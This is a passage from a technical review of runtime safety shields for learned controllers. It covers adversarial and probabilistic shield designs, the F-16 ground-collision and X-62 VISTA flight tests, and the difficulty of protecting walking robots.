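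The limits on plausibility were essential. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the requirement that predicted states resemble the training data, the opponent produced physically impossible falls. The shield became so cautious that the arm never completed the block task, and it still failed in 43% of runs. For the drifting car, doubling the permitted shift made the shield classify 73% of safe states as unsafe, and halving it made the shield miss 27% of unsafe states. With the calibrated limit, these error rates were 2% and 7%.

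Some sources of error remain after calibration. The opponent cannot produce an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. Seo and Bajcsy also warn that the 99% figure applies to runs like the recorded ones, and the opponent steers the predictions away from those.

### Whether the trained opponent is the worst one

The argument for playing against an opponent holds only if the opponent is the worst one possible, and training may not find that opponent. If D contains a more damaging disturbance than the trained opponent produces, the shield may accept a command that leads to a failure.

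Published results suggest that a controller's success against one set of disturbances can overstate its safety against others. In the pendulum tests in *MAGICS*, the controller won 78.8% of 500 games against the opponent trained alongside it but only 67.4% against an opponent from a simpler version of the method, because its own opponent had missed effective attacks. Nguyen and colleagues report that a gameplay filter on a simulated four-legged robot was safe in 84–89% of games against random disturbances but in only 3% against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

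The convergence proof in *MAGICS* shows only that training settles near a local equilibrium, so an opponent with a very different strategy may still do more damage. Oh and colleagues prove a similarly local result. A command that satisfies their constraint against the learned opponent also satisfies it against opponents with similar network parameters, provided the learned opponent is the most damaging of that group. An opponent that shoves from an unexpected direction may lie well outside that group.

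Oh and colleagues suggest statistical calibration as a further check. Engineers can simulate the controller from many states that the critic rates as safe, then raise the required value until failures are rare enough. This can expose a critic that overestimates safety, even if training hasn't converged. But the measured failure rate applies only to disturbances like those simulated. If the learned opponent generated those disturbances, a stronger opponent could cause more failures.

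Run-time checks vary in how much they cover. An imagined match simulates what would happen, so it can reveal that the critic is wrong about the current state, but it tests the controller against only one opponent. The original ISAACS shield covers more. According to a conference poster by Hsu and colleagues, it simulates the trained controller to obtain a reference path, surrounds that path with a tube like those used to check backup manoeuvres, and rejects the command if any state in the tube would break a safety requirement. The check therefore remains valid even if a weak training opponent leads to a poor backup. Hsu and colleagues tested this on a simulated race car with five state variables.

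Nguyen and colleagues note that a shield using this stronger check overrode the task controller about five times as often as one based on the exact value would have. They chose a single simulated match to avoid these extra overrides, and they advise against relying on their shield alone in any system where a catastrophic failure would be unacceptable.

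## Accepting a stated probability of failure

Engineers often model gusts and sensor noise with a normal distribution, which makes large values rare but sets no maximum. No controller can guarantee safety against every value of such a disturbance, because a large enough push will move the machine out of any safe set. The fourth approach therefore accounts for how likely each disturbance is, and requires only that the probability of failure stay below a stated limit.

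Planning for the worst case can also stop a machine from working when the disturbance is bounded. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state variable x, which has to fall to −1 without reaching −2. It changes by 0.01(x + u + w) at each step. The command u lies between −1 and 1, and the disturbance w follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at ±4. If w is always 4, x rises from anywhere above −3 whatever the command, so no starting point outside the target passes a worst-case test. If w is random, x tends to fall from zero under the command u = −1. To hold x at zero, w would have to average at least 1, and over 100 steps an average of 1 is ten standard deviations above the expected average.

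Fontanari and colleagues also compared the two kinds of planning on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained one network to estimate the probability that a fixed walking policy reaches its goal before falling, and another to evaluate the same policy against a trained opponent. They then checked both networks by running the policy 4,000 times from each of about 1,000 states. The probability network raised almost no false alarms. The opponent-based network raised more and typically also missed more of the unsafe states. A correct worst-case method should miss none, and Fontanari and colleagues suggest that the trained opponent had not found the worst disturbances. The probability network took 8.5 hours to produce, compared with six minutes for the opponent-based network.

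### Risk per step and risk per mission

A failure probability means little without the period it covers. If a machine fails with probability p at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of failing within T steps is

1 − (1 − p)^T

A failure risk of 0.0001 per step compounds to about 9.5% over 1,000 steps, which a controller sending 50 commands a second completes in 20 seconds.

| Risk per step | 1,000 steps (20 seconds) | 10,000 steps (3 min 20 s) | 180,000 steps (one hour) |
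|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.00001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 83% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 16% |

Steps are rarely independent, since a gust lasts for many of them. Designers therefore usually add up the probabilities of failure at each step, because the probability of failing at least once cannot exceed this sum, however the steps are related. For 1,000 steps, each with a failure probability of 0.0001, the upper limit is 10%. The true probability could be as low as 0.01% if the failures at every step occurred in the same rare runs.

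Adding up the risk of each step doesn't work for a machine that runs indefinitely, because the sum of any constant risk per step eventually exceeds any limit. Goodall and Belardinelli, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, point out that the total stays finite if the permitted risk falls as the inverse square of the step number. By their formula, a total risk of 1% allows about 0.1% at the first step but only one in a billion at the thousandth, so the shield must become more and more cautious.

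Fontanari and colleagues end the period when the machine completes its task, and consider the probability that it reaches the target before failing. To test whether the target mattered, they trained a version that learned only from failures, and it classified every state as unsafe, including the safe ones.

### The barrier condition in expectation

A robust control barrier function limits how fast the margin h may shrink under every disturbance within the bound. The probabilistic version applies the limit only to the average:

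E[ h(x_{k+1}) | everything up to step k ] ≥ ρ·h(x_k)

E is the expected value, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.99, the margin may shrink by 1% per step on average, although it may shrink much more in an unlucky step.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, use this condition to limit the chance that a robot leaves its safe set within K steps. Let s_k be the shortfall at step k, meaning the expected margin minus the actual one. The condition then gives h(x_k) ≥ ρ·h(x_{k−1}) − s_k, and applying it repeatedly gives

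h(x_k) ≥ ρ^k·h(x_0) − (ρ^(k−1)·s_1 + … + ρ·s_{k−1} + s_k)

The robot can leave only if the weighted shortfalls add up to more than the first term. Shortfalls average zero, so good and bad luck tend to cancel. Freedman's inequality, a theorem about sums of this kind, turns that tendency into a bound. It needs two assumptions: the variance of the next margin stays below σ², and no shortfall exceeds δ. With m = ρ^K·h(x_0) and V = Kσ²,

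chance of leaving within K steps ≤ e^(m/δ) · [V/(V + mδ)]^((V + mδ)/δ²)

Suppose a robot starts half a metre from a wall and takes 100 steps. Its position varies randomly by about a centimetre per step and is never more than 10 centimetres closer to the wall than expected.

| ρ | Average approach allowed per step at the start | Bound on the chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 mm | 33% |
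| 0.995 | 2.5 mm | 7.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.5 mm | 0.7% |

A low stated risk therefore forces the robot to approach very slowly. The true probability of failure may be well below the bound, because the inequality must hold for every distribution that meets the two assumptions.

Yang and colleagues consider the limit on the variance mild and the limit δ more restrictive. For a walking robot, they derive δ from the longest step it can take, arguing that even a fall moves the robot only a limited distance. The method thus still relies on a hard bound, but only for one step at a time.

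### Learning the gap between command and motion

The condition also requires a distribution for the disturbance. SHIELD, which Yang and colleagues have also run on a physical humanoid, learns this distribution from the robot's walking. The shield models the robot as a point with a heading and assumes the robot moves exactly as commanded. The walking controller follows commands only roughly, which leaves a gap between commanded and actual motion at each step.

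Yang and colleagues record about six minutes of walking without obstacles and use the recording to train a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates random samples of the gap. The network takes the last four positions and commands as input, so it can account for delays and momentum that the point model leaves out.

The shield first subtracts the average gap from the command, so a robot that tends to drift left receives a command slightly further to the right. It then makes the smallest further change that satisfies

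h(expected next position) − (c/2)·v ≥ ρ·h(present position)

where v is the variance of the next position along the line to the nearest obstacle, and c is the greatest curvature of h. The subtraction is necessary because SHIELD's margin levels off with distance. A robot that drifts 10 centimetres closer to an obstacle loses more margin than it would gain by drifting 10 centimetres away. Uncertainty about its position therefore lowers the expected margin.

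The user chooses an acceptable risk P for the next K steps, and the shield solves Freedman's bound for ρ. It repeats this calculation every K steps, and the risks of successive periods add up. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, a run lasted 2,000 steps, divided into 200 periods of 10. A P of 1% would give a total of 200%, which guarantees nothing about the run as a whole. Keeping the total to 10% would require a P of 0.05%.

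The simulated robot moved among randomly placed obstacles. A higher P let it travel further but led to more violations, and the measured violation rate stayed well below P. However, that rate is the share of time steps spent in violation, while P limits the chance of any violation during a period. A ten-step period with one step in violation counts as only a tenth of a violation in the measured rate, so the comparison overstates the shield's safety. The proof also covers only one obstacle at a time.

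### A backup manoeuvre with a stated risk

Goodall and Belardinelli attach a probability to Bastani's switching rule instead. Their learned model of the dynamics, a Gaussian process, predicts each next state as a normal distribution. For every proposed command, their shield does the following:

1. It predicts the distribution of the state that the command would produce.
2. It predicts how this distribution would move and spread over N steps of the backup controller.
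3. It draws an ellipsoid around the mean at each step, sized to the permitted risk per step.
4. It accepts the command if every ellipsoid avoids failure and the last one lies inside the backup set. Otherwise it sends the backup command.

A stricter limit only makes the ellipsoids larger. They extend 3.7 standard deviations from the mean for a risk of 0.0001 and 4.3 for 0.00001. Checking a risk of 0.0001 by simulation, with 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 sampled paths. The ellipsoid calculation is still slow, taking 6.5 seconds to look 100 steps ahead in a timing test on the cart and pole.

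Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with Bastani's original method (MPS) and a later extension of it (DMPS). MPS and DMPS had an exact model and faced no disturbances. The other two methods, CPO and PPO-Lag, have no shield and learn to avoid violations during training. The table gives the average return (the task score) after five training runs. It gives safe rates only for CPO and PPO-Lag, because all three shields had a safe rate of 100% at that point.

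| Task | Gaussian process | MPS | DMPS | CPO: return / safe | PPO-Lag: return / safe | Guaranteed safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 / 100% | 188 / 91% | 98% |
| The same, at a set speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152 / 98% | 171 / 81% | 98% |
| Car on a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 / 99.5% | 73.2 / 88% | 90% |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 / 100% | 32.9 / 100% | 98% |
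| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 / 94% | 34.2 / 0% | 98% |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 / 90% | 33.4 / 15% | 98% |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 / 92% | 33.4 / 0% | 98% |
| Road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 / 97% | 22.9 / 0% | 99% |
| Road in two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 / 97% | 24.1 / 7% | 99% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 / 98% | 624 / 0% | 90% |

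At the end of training, the Gaussian process shield had the highest or joint highest return on seven of the ten tasks among the methods that were always safe, even though it had to learn the dynamics. Early in training, while the model's error estimates were still poor, the shielded agent violated the limits. The shield is meant to protect a machine while it learns, so its weakness early in training is a serious limitation.

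Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables and episodes of 1,000 steps. A permitted risk of 0.0001 per step adds up to 10% over an episode, which guarantees a safe rate of at least 90%, and the robot achieved 100%. However, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. A return of 1,000 requires only staying upright for the whole episode. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the outcome to the backup controller and the small set of states in which they could verify it. The test therefore shows that this controller can balance the robot, but it is little evidence of whether the probability estimates were accurate.

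### When conditions shift

A learned distribution describes the conditions in which the machine gathered its data. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) updates the prediction while the machine runs. Its shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of neural networks prepared in advance, b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + …. It fits the weights to recent motion by least squares, so a heavier robot or a slippery floor changes the weights without requiring the networks to be retrained.

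Near a hazard, the shield samples several commands from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts an allowance for prediction error from each predicted margin, then chooses at random among the best commands that remain safe. If none is safe, it sends the one with the highest score. After each step, the shield adjusts the allowance using a version of conformal prediction, which is meant to let errors exceed the allowance only 2% of the time.

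The theorem limits the long-run share of steps in violation to

δ + q(1 − δ)

where δ is the 2% and q reflects how often the shield has no safe command to choose. Even with q at zero, a run of 1,000 steps could contain an average of 20 violations. That may be acceptable for a robot that strays briefly into a marked zone, but not for one that could fall off a ledge.

Kwon and colleagues trained simulated wheeled robots with gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varying between 0.3 and 1.7. They tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. Across four kinds of task, the method combined high returns with low violation rates. The six algorithms it was compared with had the advantage of receiving the true parameter values. A change in training that discouraged risky commands contributed to the results, since the shield worked best in combination with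 it. The shield's full check ran in 7–29% of steps.

Fontanari and colleagues tested a shield that lets a fast hopping policy, trained without disturbances, control a robot until the estimated chance that a sturdier backup policy will succeed falls below 99%. They trained this estimate with random velocity changes of up to 0.15 metres per second, then kept it fixed while varying the noise. The robot had to travel six metres without falling, in 11 sets of 100 runs at each noise level.

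| Largest disturbance | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 m/s | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 m/s | 83.1% | 91.0% |

The shield helped at every disturbance level but met its target of 99% safe runs only at the lowest. At the level used in training, the robot failed in 2.8% of runs, nearly three times the 1% allowed, and at the highest level it failed in 9%. Fontanari and colleagues believe the fast policy took the robot into states unlike those in the training data, which came from the backup policy.

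The rule may also have contributed, because it applies the 99% threshold separately at every step. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of making a fall unavoidable and otherwise leaves the robot safe. The average chance of success afterwards is 99%, so the shield accepts the command. If the policy issues such a command 100 times, the chance of a fall reaches 63%, even though every estimate was correct.

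### Whether the data can support the number

The main objection to this approach is that a stated probability is only as reliable as the data used to estimate it. Six minutes of recorded walking is too little to learn how a robot responds to a disturbance that occurs once an hour. Hard bounds often come from recorded data too, but a probabilistic shield also depends on the shape of the distribution, particularly in the tails, where there are few observations.

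Small probabilities also take many trials to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p independent trials without a failure, which is 300 trials for p = 0.01 and 30,000 for p = 0.0001. Fontanari and colleagues tested at 99% partly because higher levels would have needed many more runs. A claimed risk of 0.0001 per step therefore usually rests on an assumed distribution.

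Goodall and Belardinelli assume that predicted states follow a normal distribution. On the obstacle tasks, their statistical tests rejected this assumption at every step from the 12th to the 20th, which was the last. They consider the departures mostly negligible, and the measured skewness was small. But their limits apply at least 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, where a slight departure from normality can change the probability severalfold.

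One reply is to certify the safe set with fresh data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) build a candidate set from one collection of recorded steps and test it once on another, collected independently. If it passes, they can state with a chosen confidence that some policy keeps the machine inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies if the same data serve both purposes, because a search through many candidates may settle on one that looks safe only by luck. Testing on separate data deals well with overfitting but not with changed conditions, since data from a dry floor cannot certify a set for a wet one. The proof also needs a model with a particular linear structure whose features are known in advance.

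Another reply is to keep learning the model. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, updating the model and the shield together for models with finitely many states. They found that a cautious shield can block actions that would provide the data it needs, because it treats untried actions like those known to be dangerous. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and choose any action at random, which is hard to justify on a machine that can crash.

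More caution did not always make the result safer. In a simulated aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early on, and the shield then kept it there because the alternatives were less explored. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's target was at most a 5% chance of failure over the next 100 steps. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the unsafe share to 12.9%.

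Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when users trust such guarantees outside the modelling assumptions, or when the data cover extreme conditions poorly. They recommend treating the shield as one of several layers of protection, testing it on rare events and harder shifts, and reporting how often it triggers. Those reports can help reveal that a machine has left the conditions the stated probabilities describe.

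## What tests on aircraft show

Aircraft supply some of the best evidence on shields outside simulation, partly because they are favourable machines to protect. Four questions help to judge how much a successful test on any machine proves:

- How well do engineers know its dynamics? A poor model leaves more for the disturbance bound to cover.
- How many state variables matter to its safety? With few enough, engineers can check the shield thoroughly before the test.
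- Does it have a safe resting condition, as a car does when parked? Without one, a backup manoeuvre has nowhere to end.
- What does a failure cost? If a failure destroys the machine, engineers can afford few tests and will avoid the conditions most likely to cause one.

A fixed-wing aircraft does well on the first three. The airflow over it is complicated, but the flight control computer already converts a request for a roll rate or a load factor into movements of the control surfaces, so a shield can work with the simpler motion that results. The flight model behind Guardrails has eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but it can fly level or circle until its fuel runs low, which usually gives a pilot plenty of time to take over.

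A failure can destroy the aircraft and kill its pilot, so testers often use imaginary boundaries. A pilot can try hard to fly below an imaginary floor at 18,700 feet because nobody gets hurt if the aircraft crosses it. However, such a floor does not reproduce the turbulence and downdraughts near a real mountainside, which a ground-collision shield has to withstand.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

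The Auto GCAS recovery is a deliberately simple maneuver, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list this simplicity among the principles that make the system safe, because pilots can understand what it is doing. The system contains no machine learning. To avoid disrupting missions, it activates only after a human pilot would have pulled up.

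In two incidents over Nevada in 2020, pilots lost consciousness at 15,800 and 17,000 feet, and Auto GCAS did not take over until they were about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have been too late to recover on their own.

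Waiting this long leaves little room for a gust or a slow response, but acting earlier, with a large buffer against wind, could cause needless recoveries. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots who did so would lose the shield's protection.

Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures over 103 development flights, which ended in autumn 2010. The Air Force then tested the version for the operational fleet from autumn 2011 to summer 2014 (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If the 1,670 recoveries were independent trials, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one recovery in 550 fails. But the testers chose the conditions, so this estimate applies only to similar conditions.

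The count of aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS has grown slowly since the system entered service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In November 2023, Hobbs and Li gave the latest dated count from the laboratory's own researchers, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the Israeli business of Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, gave the same numbers as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December. Either the system has saved no more F-16s in three years or the company's figure is out of date.

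Counting saves also requires judgement, because someone has to decide what would have happened without the shield. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the Safety Center credits a version of the system on the F-22 fighter with three saves, while Lockheed Martin credits it with one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

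The larger problem is that a count of saves doesn't show how often the shield acted too late or failed to act. Shapiro reports that Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor and pilot, raised the same objection to a study he received when he reviewed the programme in 2003, after the Air Force had halted it. Mapes rejected the study because it "did not have denominators", and collected the flying hours himself.

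A more useful measure is the F-16's fatality rate from flying into terrain, which the FAA VAIL Project puts at zero since the system was installed. But Popular Science notes that a member of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's F-16 display team, died in 2018 after losing consciousness during training. The zero rate therefore depends on which aircraft and accidents are counted. Before the system entered service, Doby reported a prediction that it would eliminate 90% of such accidents.

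The service record's one advantage over the staged tests is that it samples disturbances more naturally. Pilots passed out or became disoriented unexpectedly, in whatever wind they met and with whatever load the aircraft was carrying. However, the sample is small, and the published accounts of the recoveries give heights and speeds but not the wind.

### Pilots who tried to defeat the shield

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues put Guardrails through a harsher test on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. They worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base and completed 14 planned trials in five flights. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology.

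The shield adjusted the pilot's load factor and roll rate while the pilot deliberately flew at the limits. The published results, which appeared in 2026, describe these tests in detail:

| Limits enforced | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | Load factor passed the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both limits held, with mild bobbing |
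| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned and flew along the fence |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence about 5 degrees nose-down, to meet both limits together | Aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up; both limits held |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Turned away from the fence, then came back for a second attempt while descending | Fence and floor held; the shield allowed a pull-up at the floor but capped the command at 4 g |
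| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly for 10 minutes | Fence and floor held; load factor again passed its limit slightly |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the load factor limit did not hold under the strict definition of safety, because its margin function dropped below zero.

The cause was a simplification in the model. Guardrails enforced this limit just by capping the command. In the model, the load factor N follows its command u with a simple lag:

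dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

where τ is a time constant. If u never exceeds 4, N cannot rise past 4, because its rate of change there is zero or negative. The real actuators respond in a more complicated way and overshoot. For example, if the load factor behaved like a damped spring with a damping ratio of 0.7, a jump in the command from 1 to 4 g would take it to about 4.14 g. Capping the command at 3.85 g would then keep it below 4. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin of this kind, or using a fuller model of the actuators and treating the load factor limit as a limit on the state.

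The overshoot was a fraction of a g and put nobody in danger. It is still the campaign's most informative result about disturbances, because an error in the model caused the aircraft to exceed the one limit that had no allowance for such errors.

The aircraft bobbed near the altitude limits because of how Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's. When the pilot pushed towards a limit, the blend gave more weight to the backup, which pushed the aircraft back. The backup's weight then fell, and the pilot's command took over again. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this by reducing the pilot's authority more sharply near the limit or by using a more forceful backup, but they decided that keeping the pilot partly in control mattered more. The shield also began to act relatively far from the floor, which they count as a weakness because it restricts the pilot more than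 necessary.

Some tests also caused the aircraft to lose speed rapidly. The design model leaves out changes in airspeed, and none of the enforced limits covered airspeed. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

### What the VISTA flights left untested

The 14 test points varied the limits and the pilot's behaviour, but not the wind, the aircraft's mass or the quality of its measurements. Some wind must have acted on the aircraft, but the guarantee is based on a model without wind, and the tests did not establish how much wind the shield could withstand.

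Wind could have a large effect near a geofence. At 200 metres per second, the backup turn needs about 2,350 metres in still air. A steady wind of 20 metres per second towards the fence raises this to about 2,740 metres. Guardrails keeps recalculating the backup path from the aircraft's measured position, so it would react as the drift built up. It also intervenes early, which would leave some room. The published tests do not show whether this would be enough to handle the extra 390 metres.

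The task controller was also a human in every test. A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test of the claim that a shield works with any task controller, but a learned policy can change its command at every time step, much faster than a person can move a stick. Since the bobbing arose from the interaction between pilot and backup, a faster task controller might produce a different, rougher motion. An AI pilot can fly VISTA, but these tests did not use one.

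### Whether a guarantee for a simple model carries over

Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the simplified flight model, but argue that the guarantee still gives practical assurance for the full aircraft. They cite theoretical work on barrier functions for reduced-order models, which leave out part of a machine's dynamics. Engineers have used shields based on such models on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots, sometimes treating the machine as little more than a moving point.

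The robot driving at a wall shows when this argument works. Its shield commands a velocity u = −2h, where h is the distance to the wall. Suppose the motors need time to reach that velocity, so the actual velocity v follows dv/dt = k(u − v). Since dh/dt = v, the distance obeys

d²h/dt² + k·dh/dt + 2k·h = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring. If the robot starts at rest, it never crosses the wall as long as k is at least 8 per second, which is four times the barrier's constant of 2. With k = 2, a robot that starts one metre away goes about 16 centimetres past the wall. The guarantee carries over if the machine follows its commands quickly enough relative to how fast the shield lets it approach the limit.

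The altitude and geofence results fit this account. Those limits held even though the aircraft had the same imperfect actuators, because a brief error in load factor has little effect on height. An error of 0.14 g lasting half a second changes the vertical speed by only about 0.7 metres per second.

Wind is harder to handle because fast actuators cannot remove a steady drift that the model omits. On the sloping floor, the robot comes to rest 15 centimetres past the wall, however large k is. Singletary and colleagues give no limit on how far the F-16's motion can depart from their model. The theory makes their success less surprising, but without such a limit it does not determine how much margin the aircraft needs.

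### Putting a neural network under a shield

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), a team led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, analysed a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". The task controller, a neural network trained by trial and error, would fly a wingman aircraft towards a piloted lead aircraft and join it in formation. A shield based on control barrier functions would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence.

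The plan backs up that shield with safety trips and a safety pilot. The test aircraft, either VISTA or a modified Learjet, has its own trips, which act as a second, switching shield by disconnecting the experimental controls if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions. The safety pilot can take over at any time. In Have Raider, an earlier test of automatic formation joining without a neural network, the safety pilot was the main protection, and a collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted.

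Hobbs and colleagues used systems theoretic process analysis to find hazards before building anything. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Then the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. For example, a command to turn away from the lead aircraft could be unsafe if the shield gives it when it shouldn't, fails to give it when it should, gives it too early or late, or holds it for too long or too short a time. The analyst works out how each error could happen and writes a requirement to prevent it.

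This can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous, such as when a shield and a safety pilot give conflicting commands. It does not estimate how likely those accidents are or prove that the shield will work.

The proposed flights would also avoid many disturbances. They would take place in daylight and clear weather, away from other traffic except a camera aircraft, and high enough to rule out hitting terrain. The lead aircraft would fly a planned manoeuvre, and in early tests it might be a computer simulation. These are sensible precautions for a first flight, but a successful test would provide little evidence of how a wingman would perform in cloud or turbulence.

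### The standard and the flights of AI pilots

Engineers who want approval for a learned controller can use ASTM F3269, a standard that ASTM issued in 2017 and revised in 2021. According to its title, it covers methods to "safely bound flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft "containing complex functions". Hobbs and Li describe the two editions as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. They consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. Engineers who take that route still have to choose a disturbance bound and show that it suits the aircraft.

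The clearest recent example of an AI pilot flying under such a layer comes from a company's account of its own product. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes a runtime assurance layer that the defence company Shield AI is designing to meet F3269-21, for use with its Hivemind autonomy software. Logan is a senior engineering director there. The company reports three sets of flights in 2025:

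| Month | Aircraft | What the company says happened |
|---|---|---|
| June | Cessna 170 | The system gave "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain |
| August | Believer, a remote-control aircraft | Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain and the shield intervened |
| November | Bearhawk 5 | The system handled four kinds of air-traffic conflict, and one case with traffic on one side and terrain to avoid |

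Only the August account describes the shield overriding AI software in flight. It doesn't give the number of runs, the failure rate or the wind conditions. The aircraft was small, and Hivemind was choosing waypoints, headings, speeds and altitudes, which is less direct control than a neural network has when flying in close formation. The test shows that the parts can work together on a real aircraft, but not how reliably they do so.

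AI pilots have flown larger aircraft in 2026. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that AI on VISTA evaded a simulated missile. In the Air Force's VENOM programme, an AI agent took control of a modified F-16 in flight while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it (Stassis, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, 2026). The programme has six such aircraft, and the pilot can override the software (Small Wars Journal, *The F-16 Flies With AI*, 2026). Because the safeguard in these VENOM accounts is the human pilot, the flights provide experience with AI pilots but no evidence about an automatic shield.

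### How far flight success supports a guarantee

A guarantee must hold for the worst disturbance within its bound, but a flight test covers only the disturbances that occur that day. All 14 VISTA test points succeeded, but even if they were independent and typical of later use, the failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The 1,670 Auto GCAS recoveries support a much lower failure rate, but only for the conditions in which they took place.

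The hostile pilots tested the shield only against bad commands, which it can correct. Their flights don't show whether the guarantee holds in gusts, which are beyond the shield's control. To test that, engineers would need to state the disturbance bound in advance, fly in disturbances close to it and record how much margin was left.

VISTA is well suited to testing shields against wind and model error because it can imitate other aircraft. Engineers could slow its control response, or reproduce the motion of an aircraft in a downdraught, while the shield kept using its original model. With an imaginary floor in place of the ground and a safety pilot ready to take over, they could increase the disturbance until the shield failed. Without such tests, successful flights support relying on these shields in conditions like those already flown, but do not establish a guarantee for a stated wind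 or model error.

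## What tests on walking and humanoid robots show

Walking robots are much harder to protect than aircraft because their motion is difficult to model, dozens of state variables matter, and many of these robots have no resting condition. But a fall does little damage to a small robot, so testers can pull on it until it tips over. The most direct evidence on how shields perform under outside forces comes from tests that pull four-legged robots with a rope.

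### Many joints and a floor that only pushes

Guardrails needed eight state variables. Nguyen and colleagues use 36 for a four-legged robot: six for the trunk's position and orientation, 12 for the joint angles, and 18 for the rates of change of these. By the same count, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 23 powered joints, has 58, and TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints, has 78.

The equations of motion also change whenever a foot lands or lifts. A foot can push on the floor but not pull on it, and it slips if the sideways force exceeds the available friction. A robot with its feet in the wrong place may therefore be unable to stay up, even with powerful motors.

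A simple model shows how little room there is. Treat the robot as a single mass at a constant height z above a flat foot. Its horizontal acceleration is

(g/z) × (x − p)

where x is the horizontal position of the mass and p is the point under the foot where the floor's push acts. The controller can shift p, but only as far as the edge of the foot. If the mass is above the middle of the foot when a shove gives it a speed v, the robot can stop without taking a step only if

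v ≤ r × √(g/z)

where r is the distance from the middle of the foot to its edge. TOCABI weighs about 100 kilograms and its feet are 15 centimetres wide. If its mass is centred 0.9 metres up, the sideways limit on one foot is about 0.25 metres per second. A shove of 250 newtons lasting a tenth of a second is enough to reach it. After a harder shove the robot has to step or swing its limbs, so a shield against falls has to predict where the next foot will land.

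### The missing safe stop

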